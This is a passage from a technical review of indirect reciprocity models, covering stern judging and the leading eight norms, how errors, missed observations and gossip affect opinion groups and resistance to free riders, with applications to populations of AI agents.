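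That estimate is much too low for a population of this size. When Bae and colleagues included larger groups in the calculation, the giant group shrank to about 50 of the 100 agents, in line with their simulations. The share of good opinions also supports the smaller size, though only loosely. A giant group of 90 would by itself make 81% of all opinions good, and one of 50 would make 25% good, with the smaller groups adding a little. Bae and colleagues cite a figure of around 30% from Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, who simulated far more frequent errors.

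Adding L4's lenient verdict to the judging rule gives L7, or "staying", another of the leading eight. Under this rule, one error can merge two whole groups. Bae and colleagues ran 500 simulations from random starts at each population size, and the share of populations that ended up united approached 100% as the number of agents grew.

### How far the assumptions matter

All these results require opinions to settle between errors. Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) note in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* that recovery from a single disagreement among *N* agents can take on the order of *N* log *N* rounds. For 100 agents, that is roughly 500 rounds and 50,000 judgements. Errors would therefore have to be much rarer than one in 50,000 judgements, but Pacheco and colleagues assumed one in 1,000. Uchida and Sasaki (2013) proved in *Effect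 of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity* that when errors are frequent and private, every opinion under stern judging is equally likely to be good or bad.

The models also assume that everyone sees every act and that intended help always arrives. Under stern judging, failed help matters little as long as everyone sees every act. If a donor's help fails to arrive and everyone sees a refusal, each agent's opinion of the donor becomes the opposite of its opinion of the recipient, which adds no new division. The donor's own group rates it bad until its next turn as a donor, but no agent changes groups.

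The assumption that errors are independent matters more for AI agents. If 20 agents run the same software and all misread the same log entry, the new division puts all 20 on the other side. That division still prevails with probability 1/*N*, but if it does, all 20 agents change groups together.

Every agent in these models uses the same rule. Le and colleagues instead gave some agents L4 and the rest stern judging. The L4 agents nearly always gathered in one group with slightly more than half of the stern judges. The other stern judges formed a second group, which disappeared only when almost every agent used L4.

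## When frequent errors and missed observations dissolve the groups

The two groups that Bae and colleagues found under stern judging depend on errors being very rare. Uchida and Sasaki studied the same rule without that restriction and found no groups. In their analysis, every opinion ends up random, equally likely to be good or bad. The two results are compatible because they apply to different conditions. What differs is the number of mistakes the whole population makes per act, which depends on both its size and each agent's error rate.

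### Opinions as random as coin tosses

Uchida and Sasaki modelled what share of opinions would be good in the long run. In their model, a share *q* of a very large population sees each act. Each observer independently reaches the wrong verdict with probability *e*, and intended help fails with probability *f*. An observer's verdict depends on its own opinion of the recipient and on the donor's opinion of the recipient, which influences the act. The share of good opinions therefore depends on how often two agents agree, which depends on the opinions of three agents, and so on without end. Under stern judging, however, the three-agent terms cancel, leaving two equations with two unknowns.

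If everyone sees every act and judges it correctly, the share of good opinions is 1/(1 + *f*), where *f* is the share of intended help that fails. At *f* = 0.1, that is 91%. Once observers miss or misjudge some acts, however few, Uchida and Sasaki find that the only meaningful solution is 1/2. Errors do much less harm when everyone shares the same opinions. In the model of Kim and Murase, where each agent has a single reputation, the best rules keep a share 1 − *e* of reputations good. At *e* = 0.01, that is 99%, compared with 50% for stern judges who keep their own opinions.

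Uchida and Sasaki also simulated 100 agents that all began with good opinions of one another, with *q* = 0.99 and *e* = 0.01. After 50 rounds the opinion matrix had stripes, because a failed attempt to help turned nearly everyone against the donor at once. Disagreements then spread, and after 5,000 rounds the matrix looked disordered.

Their explanation, that stern judging cannot repair a disagreement, is too strong, because two observers who disagree about an agent will agree again once they both see it deal with a recipient they agree about. But a disagreement is just as likely to spread as to disappear, so nothing offsets the new ones that errors keep adding.

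Fujimoto and Ohtsuki calculated what share of the population rates each agent good. Suppose 90% of observers rate a recipient good, and observers misjudge 10% of acts. A donor that helps this recipient is then rated good by 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of observers. If another agent helps that donor, only 76% rate the new helper good. A refusal reverses the shares, so a donor that refused the first recipient would be rated good by 18%. Each further step brings the share closer to 50%.

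Under stern judging, about half of the population rates each agent good. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki calculate that this share has a variance of 1/(4*N*), which means a typical deviation of five percentage points among 100 agents. Neither error rate affects this result. Agents' reputations differ more under other rules. With errors of 10%, image scoring leads about 90% of observers to rate half of the agents good and about 10% to rate the other half good, because it ignores the recipient's reputation. Under simple standing, about 90% of observers rate most agents good, but this share drops to 18% for a donor that refuses to help one of these agents.

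### How quickly agreement fades

The following calculation does not come from any of these papers, but it needs only the multiplication rule for stern judging. Let *a* be the donor's act, +1 for help and −1 for a refusal. Let *s*₁ be +1 if observer 1 judges the act correctly and −1 if it makes a mistake, and define *s*₂ in the same way for observer 2. If both see the act, the product of their new opinions of the donor is

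σ′(1, d) × σ′(2, d) = σ(1, r) × σ(2, r) × *a*² × *s*₁ × *s*₂.

The act cancels because *a*² is 1 whether the donor helped or refused. On average, *s*₁ and *s*₂ are each 1 − 2*e*, so the expected agreement about the donor is the agreement about the recipient multiplied by (1 − 2*e*)².

At *e* = 0.01 this factor is 0.96, so expected agreement halves after about 17 updates per agent. After 50 updates per agent (5,000 rounds among 100 agents), about 14% remains. This fits the simulation by Uchida and Sasaki, in which missed acts did further damage. The same factor applies to members of opposing groups, whose agreement rises from −1 towards 0.

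Expected agreement does not show whether groups exist, however, because it also falls to zero when errors are very rare and agents drift between two groups. Groups exist if two observers, at a given moment, agree about nearly everyone or nearly nobody, rather than about roughly half of the agents.

To find out, give each agent a plus if observers 1 and 2 agree about it and a minus if they disagree. After each act, the donor takes over the recipient's sign, unless exactly one of the two observers makes a mistake, which reverses it. Copying makes the signs more uniform and mistakes mix them up again. Let *M* be the long-run average product of two agents' signs. When one of these two agents acts as donor, the other is its recipient with probability 1/(*N* − 1), and their signs then match unless there is a mistake. Otherwise, the donor copies the sign of some third agent. This gives

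*M* = (1 − 2*e*)² × [1/(*N* − 1) + *M* × (*N* − 2)/(*N* − 1)],

which for small *e* is close to

*M* = 1/(1 + 4*eN*).

The population is united or split into clear groups when *M* is near 1, and has no groups when *M* is near 0. The product *eN* is the average number of mistakes that *N* observers make about one act, so groups last only if *eN* is small. The next table shows the typical size of the agreement between two observers, ignoring its sign (the root mean square).

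| Assessment error rate | Mistakes per act, 100 agents | Typical agreement, 100 agents | Mistakes per act, 10,000 agents | Typical agreement, 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.85 | 10 | 0.16 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 0.45 | 100 | 0.05 |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 0.17 | 1,000 | 0.02 |
| Coin tosses | – | 0.10 | – | 0.01 |

The contradiction comes from different assumptions about population size. Bae and colleagues let the error rate shrink towards zero in a population of fixed size, so *eN* also goes to zero and the groups survive. Uchida and Sasaki assumed an infinite population, where any error rate above zero produces infinitely many mistakes about every act.

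It also means that recognisable groups can survive at error rates well above those in the analysis by Bae and colleagues, which requires opinions to settle completely between errors. A hundred AI agents that misjudge one act in a thousand should still form clear groups, but ten thousand agents with the same error rate should not. The lack of groups hardly helps them, because a good reputation then brings no benefit and any request may be refused.

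All of this assumes that observers make mistakes independently. If two observers always make the same mistakes, as copies of one model might, *s*₁ × *s*₂ is always 1 and their agreement doesn't fade.

### Failed help that everyone sees

Failed help that everyone sees leaves agreement intact, since *a*² is 1 in any case. The failure only puts the donor on the wrong side until its next act, or for longer if that act is another failed attempt to help. Meanwhile, the donor keeps helping its old friends, and their opponents help the donor.

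Isagozawa and colleagues tested this with 100, 200 and 400 agents, mostly starting from random opinions of which 70% were good. Their measure of group structure, DEG1, uses one agent's opinions to predict everyone else's. It predicts that two agents will rate each other good if the reference agent rates them alike, and bad if it rates them differently. DEG1 is the average score of these predictions, counting +1 for each correct one and −1 for each wrong one. It equals 1 if the population consists of two perfect groups and is close to 0 if opinions are random.

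When everyone saw every act, DEG1 fell linearly as the rate of failed help rose, and the line was the same for all three population sizes. The population still had two opinion groups, but they were no longer fully exclusive.

Isagozawa and colleagues report this from simulations, but it also follows from the multiplication rule. An agent is on the wrong side exactly when its latest act was a failed attempt to help. With groups of 70% and 30%, donors intend to help in a little under 58% of meetings. If a tenth of those attempts fail, just under 6% of agents are on the wrong side at any time. All of a misplaced agent's opinions count as −1 instead of +1, so DEG1 should be about 0.89. This result does not depend on the number of agents, whereas independent assessment errors do more damage in larger populations.

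### Missed acts before and after groups form

Once the groups are complete, an agent loses nothing by missing an act, because a new verdict on a donor is always the same as the old one. While opinions are still random, however, the old opinion differs from the new verdict about half of the time, so missing an act does much the same damage as misjudging it.

The simulations by Isagozawa and colleagues show both effects. In runs that started with two complete groups and had no failed help, missed acts did not break up the groups. In runs that started with random opinions, two imperfect groups formed only if the population was small and agents missed few acts. With 400 agents, a smaller share of missed acts was enough to prevent groups from forming than with 100. This makes sense if the outcome depends on how many agents miss each act. At *q* = 0.99, that number is one in a population of 100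 and four in a population of 400.

Oishi and colleagues found a similar limit in networks where agents can't observe certain others at all. In dense networks, groups form only if each agent lacks a link to at most about one other, however large the population is. Their approximate calculation uses the product of the three opinions in a triangle, which averages 1 when there are two complete groups and 0 when opinions are random. If each agent lacks links to *c* others on average, this average settles at 1/(1 + *c*), or 0.5 for one missing link and 0.2 for four. Groups also have to be very nearly complete to be sure of surviving. In simulations that began with two groups in which 99% of opinions fitted the division, some populations completed their groups, but the others became as disordered as populations that had started with random opinions.

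These results limit Uchida and Sasaki's claim that missed acts alone make opinions random. Their calculation assumes that when one observer sees an act and another misses it, the first observer's verdict is independent of the second's existing opinion. In a population that is already divided, group membership determines both the verdict and the opinion, so the calculation doesn't apply.

Failed help and missed acts do more damage together than either does alone. When a tenth of intended help failed and agents also missed some acts, Isagozawa and colleagues found that it no longer mattered whether the population had started with complete groups. They don't explain why, but an example suggests a reason. Suppose A tries to help B and fails, and 90 of 100 agents see it. Those 90 reverse their opinion of A, while the other ten keep their old one. Members of the same group now disagree about A,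 and they can come to disagree about anyone who deals with A. If everyone had seen the failure, their agreement would have survived. Because ten agents missed it, the failure has much the same effect as ten separate misjudgements.

Agents in this model base their opinions only on the last act they saw. Isagozawa and colleagues mention that a longer memory made the two groups more robust to missed acts. AI agents that keep long logs might therefore stay divided in conditions where agents with shorter memories would not.

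### Missed acts and failed help under judging

Isagozawa and colleagues also simulated the judging norm (L8). When agents saw everything and help never failed, many exclusive groups formed from random initial opinions. Large groups formed more easily when more of those opinions were good. When few were good, group sizes roughly followed a power law, with many small groups and a few large ones. The distribution was almost the same for populations of 100 and 200.

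DEG1 works only for two groups, so the study also used DEG2, the share of good opinions that are mutual. Missed acts alone left DEG2 at 1, but the groups were smaller and good opinions were fewer. This is probably because, under the judging rule, a bad donor can recover only by helping a good recipient, and observers that miss that act keep rating the donor bad. Failed help alone lowered DEG2 almost in a straight line, as some agents came to rate members of other groups good. Missed acts and failed help together destroyed the groups.

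A further test mixed 90 agents that used judging with 10 that used a different rule. Agents missed a tenth of acts, a tenth of intended help failed, and *b* was 10 and *c* was 5. After 60,000 rounds, the judging agents had earned more on average than agents that used stern judging, image scoring or simple standing, and more than agents that always helped or never helped. They did not beat a stricter form of standing, under which a bad donor that refuses a bad recipient stays bad. Judging can therefore be advantageous even when its groups are breaking up. But the mix of agents stayed fixed during each run, so the test does not show which rule would spread.

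### Telling groups from disorder

Half of all opinions are good whether agents split into two equal groups or form their opinions by coin toss, so that share alone is not enough to distinguish the two cases. Bae and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's result, which they cite as partial support for their own prediction of two groups.

The variance that Fujimoto and Ohtsuki calculated doesn't show whether there are groups either. When errors are very rare, the sizes of the two groups vary over time like the number of heads in *N* coin tosses. The share of agents that rate a given agent good then also averages 1/2, with a variance of about 1/(4*N*). The distribution is the same with groups and without them, which may be why the error rates don't affect their result.

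The next table compares several measures in large populations, with values that follow from the definitions. Imbalance, which Oishi and colleagues use, is 1 minus the average product of the three opinions in a triangle.

| Measure | Everyone rated good | Two equal groups | Ten equal groups | Coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of good opinions | 100% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| DEG1 | 1 | 1 | −0.44 | 0 |
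| DEG2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Imbalance | 0 | 0 | 1.44 | 1 |
| Typical agreement of two observers, ignoring its sign | 1 | 1 | 0.65 | 0 |

DEG1 and imbalance identify two groups reliably but not ten, because three agents from three different groups are all enemies, and both measures count that as a contradiction. DEG2 works for any number of groups, but Isagozawa and colleagues describe it as zero when the groups have broken up, and it is 0.5 if opinions are set by coin toss, because half of all good opinions are then mutual by chance. It can also equal 1 without any exclusive groups, for example if A is on good terms with both B and C while B and C refuse each other. None of the last four measures can distinguish two groups from a population in which everyone rates everyone good, so a study also has to report the share of good opinions.

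Krellner and Han (2023), in *We both think you did wrong*, measured agreement, the probability that two agents hold the same opinion of a third, separately from average reputation. If a share *g* of opinions is good, chance alone would produce agreement of *g*² + (1 − *g*)². They simulated 100 agents under 171 strategies, each with 15 combinations of error rates. When everyone saw every act, agreement was at least 0.05 above chance in about a quarter of the results for agents whose help depended on their opinion of the recipient. Agreement fell as fewer agents saw each act, and with a single observer it was almost exactly at chance.

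This measure shows whether a population agrees on who is good and who is bad, but it can miss exclusive groups. With two equal groups, half of all opinions are good, and two randomly chosen agents agree about a third agent half of the time, as chance predicts.

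## Whether divided cooperation survives free riders

Nearly all the agents so far have been discriminators. A free rider never helps anyone, so it never incurs the cost *c*. If free riders earn more than discriminators, companies that compare earnings have a reason to stop their agents from helping.

### Why a split feeds free riders

Under stern judging, everyone in a united population rates a free rider bad after its first refusal, but in a divided population every refusal earns it a good reputation with one of the groups. For example, in a population of 100 agents split into groups of 70 and 30, if a free rider refuses a member of the larger group, that group rates it bad, but the 30 others rate it good for refusing an enemy and will help it until its next turn as a donor. If it refuses a member of the smaller group, the other 70 will help it.

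The free rider's latest refusal was to a member of the larger group 70% of the time, so on average 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 70 = 42 of the 100 agents help it. With *b* = 10 and *c* = 5, it earns 4.2 from one turn in each role. The discriminators give and receive help in 58% of meetings and earn 2.9.

In general, a free rider earns 2*p*(1 − *p*)*b* and the average discriminator earns [*p*² + (1 − *p*)²](*b* − *c*), where *p* is the share of agents in one of the groups. Oishi and colleagues proved that discriminators using stern judging are evolutionarily stable exactly when

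*b*/*c* > ½ [1/(2*p* − 1)² + 1].

| Groups in a population of 100 | *b*/*c* must exceed | Average discriminator earns (*b* = 10, *c* = 5) | Free rider earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 and 10 | 1.28 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| 70 and 30 | 3.63 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| 55 and 45 | 50.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 50 and 50 | no value is enough | 2.5 | 5.0 |

With *b* = 10 and *c* = 5, discriminators withstand free riders only if the larger group contains at least 79% of the agents. Agents that help everyone are no threat here, because they receive as much help as the average discriminator but lose *c* every turn by helping.

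The threshold is an average over both groups, so it can be met even when members of the smaller group would earn more by free riding. With groups of 90 and 10, a discriminator in the smaller group earns only 0.5, but it would earn 1.8 if it stopped helping. The same payoffs imply that members of the smaller group always gain by free riding, however large *b* is. A company whose agent is in that group therefore has a reason to stop it from helping.

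The proof assumes that everyone sees every act and judges it correctly, and that free riders are rare and judge others by the same rule as everyone else. It also assumes that *p*, the initial chance of a good opinion, fixes the group sizes permanently, but occasional errors slowly even out the groups. At the rate Bae and colleagues derived, a united population of 100 would fall below the 79% mark after about 2,700 errors. In the long run it would typically be split about 55 to 45, and *b* would have to be more than 50 times *c*.

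### The leading eight with noisy information

More frequent errors prevent lasting groups, but they don't keep free riders out. *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) tested all of the leading eight rules with more frequent errors. *Evolution of cooperation via (in)direct reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, 2021), a thesis that includes this study, describes the design. In a population of 50, each agent saw 90% of acts and misjudged 5% of those it saw. Helping cost 1 and was worth 5 to the recipient. Each rule competed with free riders and with agents that helped everyone. Agents tended to copy others that earned more, and very occasionally one tried a strategy at random.

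| Rule | Good donor helps a bad recipient | Bad donor refuses a bad recipient | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 (standing) | good | bad | The rule is moderately common |
| L2 (consistent standing) | bad | bad | The rule prevails |
| L3 (simple standing) | good | good | Free riders prevail |
| L4 | good | good | Free riders prevail |
| L5 | bad | good | Free riders prevail |
| L6 (stern judging) | bad | good | Free riders prevail |
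| L7 (staying) | good | bad | The rule is moderately common |
| L8 (judging) | bad | bad | The rule and free riders coexist without cooperation |

Free riders prevailed under exactly the four rules that approve of a bad donor for refusing to help a bad recipient. As Schmid points out, a free rider can earn a good reputation under these rules by refusing to help another free rider.

The other four rules don't let agents regain a good reputation this way, but judging gives them too few other ways to do so. Under judging, a bad donor can recover only by helping a recipient that the observer rates good, and such recipients become scarce as errors accumulate. Eventually everyone rates everyone bad, and the agents behave just like free riders. L2 differs from judging only when both donor and recipient are bad. Under L2, the donor then helps, and observers rate it good for doing so.

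Even L1, L2 and L7 did not restore full cooperation. Agents typically helped in less than 70% of meetings when Schmid and her co-authors varied the benefit, the error rate and the share of acts seen. L2 was also vulnerable to a rule that differed from it only in rating a good donor bad for refusing a bad recipient. A single agent using that rule could out-earn the L2 agents if the benefit was between 1.5 and 5 times the cost.

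With 50 agents at these error rates, observers make more than two mistakes about each act. That is too many for clear groups to last, and stern judges in the simulations ended up with random opinions of everyone. Schmid's account, in which small disagreements eventually break a community into subgroups that approve only of their own members, therefore does not fit stern judging here. Free riders beat a disordered population in this case, whereas in the model of Oishi and colleagues they can beat one divided into clear groups.

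### Simple standing against stern judging

A later analysis produced more favourable results for simple standing. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023), in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, tested each of the 16 rules that Oishi and colleagues had examined against a small minority using any of the other 15. The population was very large, everyone saw every act, and observers made independent assessment errors at a rate *e*. All the agents were discriminators, so they differed only in how they judged. A free rider in this model is an agent whose rule is to rate everyone bad.

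Only three rules could be evolutionarily stable:

- **Rating everyone bad** is always stable.
- **Simple standing** is stable if *b*/*c* lies between a lower and an upper bound. Below the lower bound image scoring can invade, and above the upper bound a rule that rates everyone good can. With errors of 10%, simple standing was stable at *b*/*c* = 3 but not at 1.1 or 20.
- **Shunning**, which approves only of helping a good recipient, is stable in a narrow range. Agents then help in only about a share *e* of meetings, so it hardly counts as cooperation.

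Stern judging is never stable in this model. Half of the population rates any given agent good, whether it is a stern judge or a free rider. Both therefore receive the same amount of help, but only stern judges lose payoff by giving it. Under simple standing with errors of 1%, about 99% of observers rate most agents good, but only about 2% rate most free riders good. Agents help in about 98% of meetings, because helping ends disagreements about the donor under simple standing but not under stern judging.

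### Why independent opinions defeat every rule

Simple standing works in that model because everyone sees the same acts. If only one agent sees each act, agents form their opinions from different evidence. In *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity*, Perret, Krellner and Han (2021) searched for stable strategies under private assessment among 256 kinds of discriminator, plus unconditional helpers and free riders. Without errors, 15 cooperative strategies were stable for at least some values of *b*/*c*, whatever the initial share of good opinions. Their rules include simple standing and L4. All 15 approve of a good donor that helps a bad recipient, which rules out stern judging and judging. Once the agents made errors, only free riding remained stable.

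Murase and Hilbe proved why. Suppose A can help B, and C is the only observer. A's gain from helping depends on C's opinion of B, because C will use that opinion to judge A. If opinions are statistically independent, A can't infer C's opinion of B from its own, so it has no reason to treat agents it rates good differently from those it rates bad. It should help everyone if the expected gain in reputation is worth more than *c*, and nobody if it is worth less.

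To calculate this gain, let *h* be the share of opinions that are good. Let *G* be the amount by which helping, rather than refusing, raises the chance of a good verdict from an observer that rates the recipient good. Let *B* be the same amount for an observer that rates the recipient bad. Helping then pays if

*b* × [*hG* + (1 − *h*)*B*] > *c*.

Under stern judging, *G* is 1 − 2*e*, *B* is −(1 − 2*e*) and *h* is one half. The bracket is therefore zero, and free riders do best. Under simple standing, *G* is also 1 − 2*e*, but *B* is zero because observers approve of anything done to a bad recipient. With errors of 2%, *h* is 0.875 and the bracket is 0.84. If *b* = 10 and *c* = 5, helping anyone brings 8.4 at a cost of 5, so unconditional helpers earn more than simple standers. Unconditional helpers are harmless in themselves, but free riders can exploit them once they are common.

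If the gain equals *c*, all strategies earn the same. Discriminators can then persist for a while, but nothing prevents other strategies from replacing them by chance. So no cooperative rule is evolutionarily stable when opinions are independent. This also holds for rules that use more information or finer grades of reputation, because the donor still learns nothing about the observer's opinion.

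### How correlation connects the results

Murase and Hilbe measure the correlation between agents' opinions by *h*_G, the probability that one agent rates a third agent good, given that another does. It equals *h*, the overall probability of a good rating, if opinions are independent, and 1 under public assessment. *h*_B is the probability that one agent rates a third agent good, given that another rates it bad.

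A donor's own opinion now carries some information about the observer's. To find out whether helping pays, we replace *h* in the inequality above with *h*_G if the donor rates the recipient good, and with *h*_B if it rates the recipient bad. Discriminating is the best policy if helping pays in the former case and not in the latter. For stern judging this means

*b*/*c* > 1/[(1 − 2*e*)(2*h*_G − 1)].

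When *h*_G = 1, this is the public-assessment condition of Glynatsi and colleagues, and at *e* = 0.05 it requires *b* to be only 1.11 times *c*. The required benefit grows without limit as *h*_G falls towards one half.

Murase and Hilbe simulated 100 agents that saw every act and misjudged 2% of them. Under stern judging, *h*_G was 0.5, so no benefit *b* was large enough to make discriminators stable. Under simple standing, *h*_G was about 0.98, and discriminators were stable if *b* was roughly between one and two times *c*.

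The same formula covers exclusive groups. If the groups contain shares *p* and 1 − *p* of the agents,

*h*_G = [*p*³ + (1 − *p*)³]/[*p*² + (1 − *p*)²].

That is 0.89 for groups of 90 and 10, 0.64 for 70 and 30, and 0.5 for two equal groups. Inserting this expression with *e* = 0 gives exactly the threshold of Oishi and colleagues. Two equal groups have the same *h*_G as coin-toss opinions, so free riders do equally well against both. Agreement within a group doesn't help the population resist free riders if the other group always takes the opposite view.

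Correlation also explains why the studies reached such different conclusions about simple standing. Perret and colleagues let one agent see each act, which makes opinions independent, whereas Fujimoto and Ohtsuki let everyone see it, which gives simple standing a high *h*_G.

### Where the models still disagree

The simulations by Hilbe and colleagues remain a puzzle, because simple standing lost even though 90% of agents saw each act. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki attribute this to a difference in method. Their own analysis asked whether a rare strategy earns more than the residents in a very large population, while Hilbe and colleagues calculated how likely a single newcomer's strategy is to take over a small population, where chance matters.

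The invaders also differ. Under simple standing with rare errors, an agent has misjudged about half of the recipients it rates bad, and most observers rate those recipients good. Helping a recipient it rates bad therefore gains the agent *b* about half of the time. Unconditional helpers can invade if *b* is more than twice the cost *c*, and Hilbe and colleagues set it at five times *c*.

The generous agents in Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's model try to rate everyone good, but they make assessment errors like other agents and refuse to help those they misjudge, so they are not quite unconditional helpers. These mistaken refusals damage their reputations. The next table compares the two kinds of invader. Its values do not come from either paper, but they follow from the assumptions of Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's model.

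| Assessment error rate | Agents that always help invade above *b*/*c* = | Agents that rate everyone good, but err, invade above *b*/*c* = |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0 | 26 |
| 5% | 2.0 | 6.4 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 4.4 |

With the values Hilbe and colleagues used, simple standing would resist the erring kind but not the unconditional kind. Murase and Hilbe say their upper limit of about two reproduces Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's results, but Fujimoto and Ohtsuki report that the stable range widens as errors become rarer. For AI agents, the lower limit is the safer guide, because a company can easily program an agent to accept every request without consulting its log.

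An invasion by unconditional helpers need not end cooperation. When Schmid and her co-authors made 1% of strategy changes random, L1, L2 and L7 could each coexist with unconditional helpers and sustain cooperation much of the time. Murase and Hilbe's proof does not rule out such mixtures, because it allows at most two strategies at once. They note that simple standing and unconditional helpers coexisted in competition with free riders in earlier models, but nobody knows whether that mixture would withstand a wider range of strategies.

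Recent work has varied the game as well as the invading strategies. Peña and colleagues found in 2026 that L2 is the only one of the leading eight that is stable in every kind of two-player dilemma they examined, including games in which the best reply to a defector is to cooperate. L2 also did best in the noisy 2018 simulations, but Peña and colleagues left open whether their result holds under private assessment. *Indirect reciprocity in the public goods game with collective reputations* (2025) kept the error and observation rates of the 2018 study but had agents contribute to a common pool in groups of ten and judge whole groups. The leading eight sustained cooperation best when the standard for judging a group was moderate rather than very lax or very strict.

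It is also unclear whether cooperation survives invaders that judge differently. Oishi and colleagues, and Murase and Hilbe, considered only invaders that act differently but judge like everyone else. Murase and Hilbe suggest that an agent whose rule brings its opinions closer to those of others might be able to invade even a population that resists every free rider.

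## Rules and institutions that restore agreement

Discriminators withstand free riders only if they mostly agree about who is good, so most proposed repairs aim to increase agreement. Researchers usually test these repairs on the random disagreement that frequent errors cause. Exclusive groups are a different problem because the members of each group agree perfectly with one another. Some repairs that end random disagreement would leave such groups in place.

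### Occasional generosity

*The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* tested two ways of forgiving. Under assessment generosity, an observer sometimes records a good opinion when it should record a bad one under its rule. Under action generosity, a donor sometimes helps a recipient it should refuse under its rule. The next table shows the effect on L1 agents that shared a population of 90 with equal numbers of free riders and unconditional helpers. Observers misread 5% of acts.

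| Generosity | L1 agents rate one another bad | L1 agents rate free riders good |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6% | 7.5% |
| In assessment, 5% of the time | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| In action, 5% of the time | 10.9% | 7.4% |

Assessment generosity backfires because nobody else knows about it. If A privately pardons a free rider, A then thinks badly of agents that refuse to help the free rider. Action generosity causes no such misunderstanding because everyone can see an act of help. Under stern judging, too, an unexpected act of help leaves agreement unchanged, but a private pardon has the same effect as any other assessment error.

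Even action generosity achieved little once strategies could spread. It raised cooperation only under L7, where the best rate was about 8%, and free riders still prevailed most of the time. L3 to L6 and L8 failed at every level of generosity. A generous donor loses *c* and may also lose its reputation with observers who rate the recipient bad. Generosity can work under image scoring, where all help earns a good reputation. L4 avoids the problem differently, because all its observers pardon the same act.

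### Scores instead of good or bad

Schmid and colleagues let each observer keep a score for every agent, from −5 to +5 in most of their simulations. A good verdict adds a point and a bad one removes one. Scores of 0 or more count as good.

A single mistake then rarely matters. An agent at +5 must collect six more bad verdicts than good ones before an observer refuses to cooperate with it. If observers misread 5% of acts but otherwise agree that everyone is good, about one opinion in 47 million is bad, according to a random-walk calculation. Disagreements also disappear faster. In simulations without further errors, a population of *N* agents recovered from one disagreement in roughly *N* to 1.3*N* rounds.

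With 50 agents, 5% errors and *b* at five times *c*, agents used L1, L2 and L7 more than 80% of the time, and cooperation under these rules approached 90%. On average, almost 70% of the population used Judging (L8), which had produced no cooperation when opinions were only good or bad. L3 to L6 still lost to free riders, even though agents using these rules now rated one another good, because a free rider's score can still recover when it refuses to help other bad agents. Agreement among discriminators is therefore not enough if their rule is too lenient towards free riders.

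Finer scores also take longer to expose an agent that stops helping. Schmid and colleagues found that a moderate number of levels worked best, but L2's share of the population fell from 89% with two levels to 46% with three.

The same slowness would protect exclusive groups. Under stern judging, an outsider is judged bad whether it helps its friends or refuses its enemies, so its score stays near −5. With 5% errors, only about one in 2.5 million opinions of outsiders would be good at any time. Schmid and colleagues' reputation simulations avoid this problem because they start with all opinions good, but a population that adopted scores after it had split would probably stay split.

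### Judging from the donor's point of view

Much disagreement arises because an observer judges a donor by an opinion of the recipient that the donor doesn't share. Radzvilavicius, Stewart and Plotkin (2019), in *Evolution of empathetic moral evaluation*, let observers use the donor's opinion of the recipient instead, with probability *E*. Under stern judging, the verdict on a discriminator is then

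σ(d, r) × σ(d, r) = +1.

An observer that takes the donor's view approves when the donor acts on its own rating of the recipient, even if the observer rates the recipient differently. If all observers always took the donor's view and made no errors, two exclusive groups would dissolve once each agent had taken a turn as donor. A free rider would still lose its good reputation, because it refuses to help recipients that it rates good.

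The values in the next table follow from the equations of Radzvilavicius and colleagues for stern judging in a very large population, assuming that 2% of assessments are wrong and every attempt to help succeeds.

| *E* | Observers that rate a discriminator good | Observers that rate a rare free rider good | *b*/*c* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | no value is enough |
| 0.25 | 65% | 35% | 2.2 |
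| 0.5 | 88% | 14% | 1.2 |
| 0.75 | 96% | 6% | 1.06 |
| 1 | 98% | 4% | 1.04 |

Taking the donor's view half the time thus gives most of the benefit. In simulations with 100 agents, stern judging produced the most cooperation of the four rules tested when *E* was high, but image scoring did better when *E* was near zero.

Agents may not acquire this habit by copying whoever earns more. If errors are rare, the formula for stern judging implies that *E* rises only if it exceeds about *c*/*b*, and then settles near 1 − *c*/*b*. If *b* is five times *c*, the threshold is about 0.2 and *E* settles near 0.8. Below the threshold, the habit disappears and free riders take over. With *b* = 10 and *c* = 5, the habit disappears whatever the starting value of *E*.

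Observers also need to know what the donor really thought of the recipient. Radzvilavicius and colleagues warn that agents might rate everyone bad so they can refuse to help without being punished. Making AI agents publish their ratings in advance would expose excuses invented afterwards, but it wouldn't stop an agent from rating everyone bad from the start.

In one model in *Indirect Reciprocity with Private Assessments*, Krellner (2024) addressed the mismatch by having donors act on other agents' opinions of the recipient instead of their own. He calls this "pleasing" and found that it can stabilise cooperation. He also found that reputation works well under private assessment if observers judge only agents that have promised to cooperate.

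### How much gossip is enough

Agents can also exchange opinions before acting on them. Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023), in *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*, added a period of gossip after each period of private observation. In one version, every agent repeatedly asks a random peer about a third agent and adopts the answer. In the other, each agent consults a single designated source with some probability. Kawakatsu and colleagues showed that the two versions are mathematically equivalent once the parameters are converted.

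Gossip works by giving opinions a common origin. If *E* is now the probability that two agents' opinions of a third come from the same original opinion, the equations for stern judging are identical to those for taking the donor's view, so the table above also applies to gossip.

Kawakatsu and colleagues derived the minimum amount of gossip that stabilises cooperation. For stern judging with *b* = 10, *c* = 5, 2% assessment errors and no other faults, their assumptions imply that *E* must exceed 0.27. If gossip comes from a single source, two agents share its opinion only when both consult it, so each must consult it about 52% of the time. If agents instead gossip with random peers, *E* after *T* rounds is 1 − e^(−*T*/*N*). A population of 100 therefore needs about 32 rounds after every period of observation, and a population of 10,000 needs about 3,200. If *b* is five times *c*, 11 rounds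 are enough for 100 agents.

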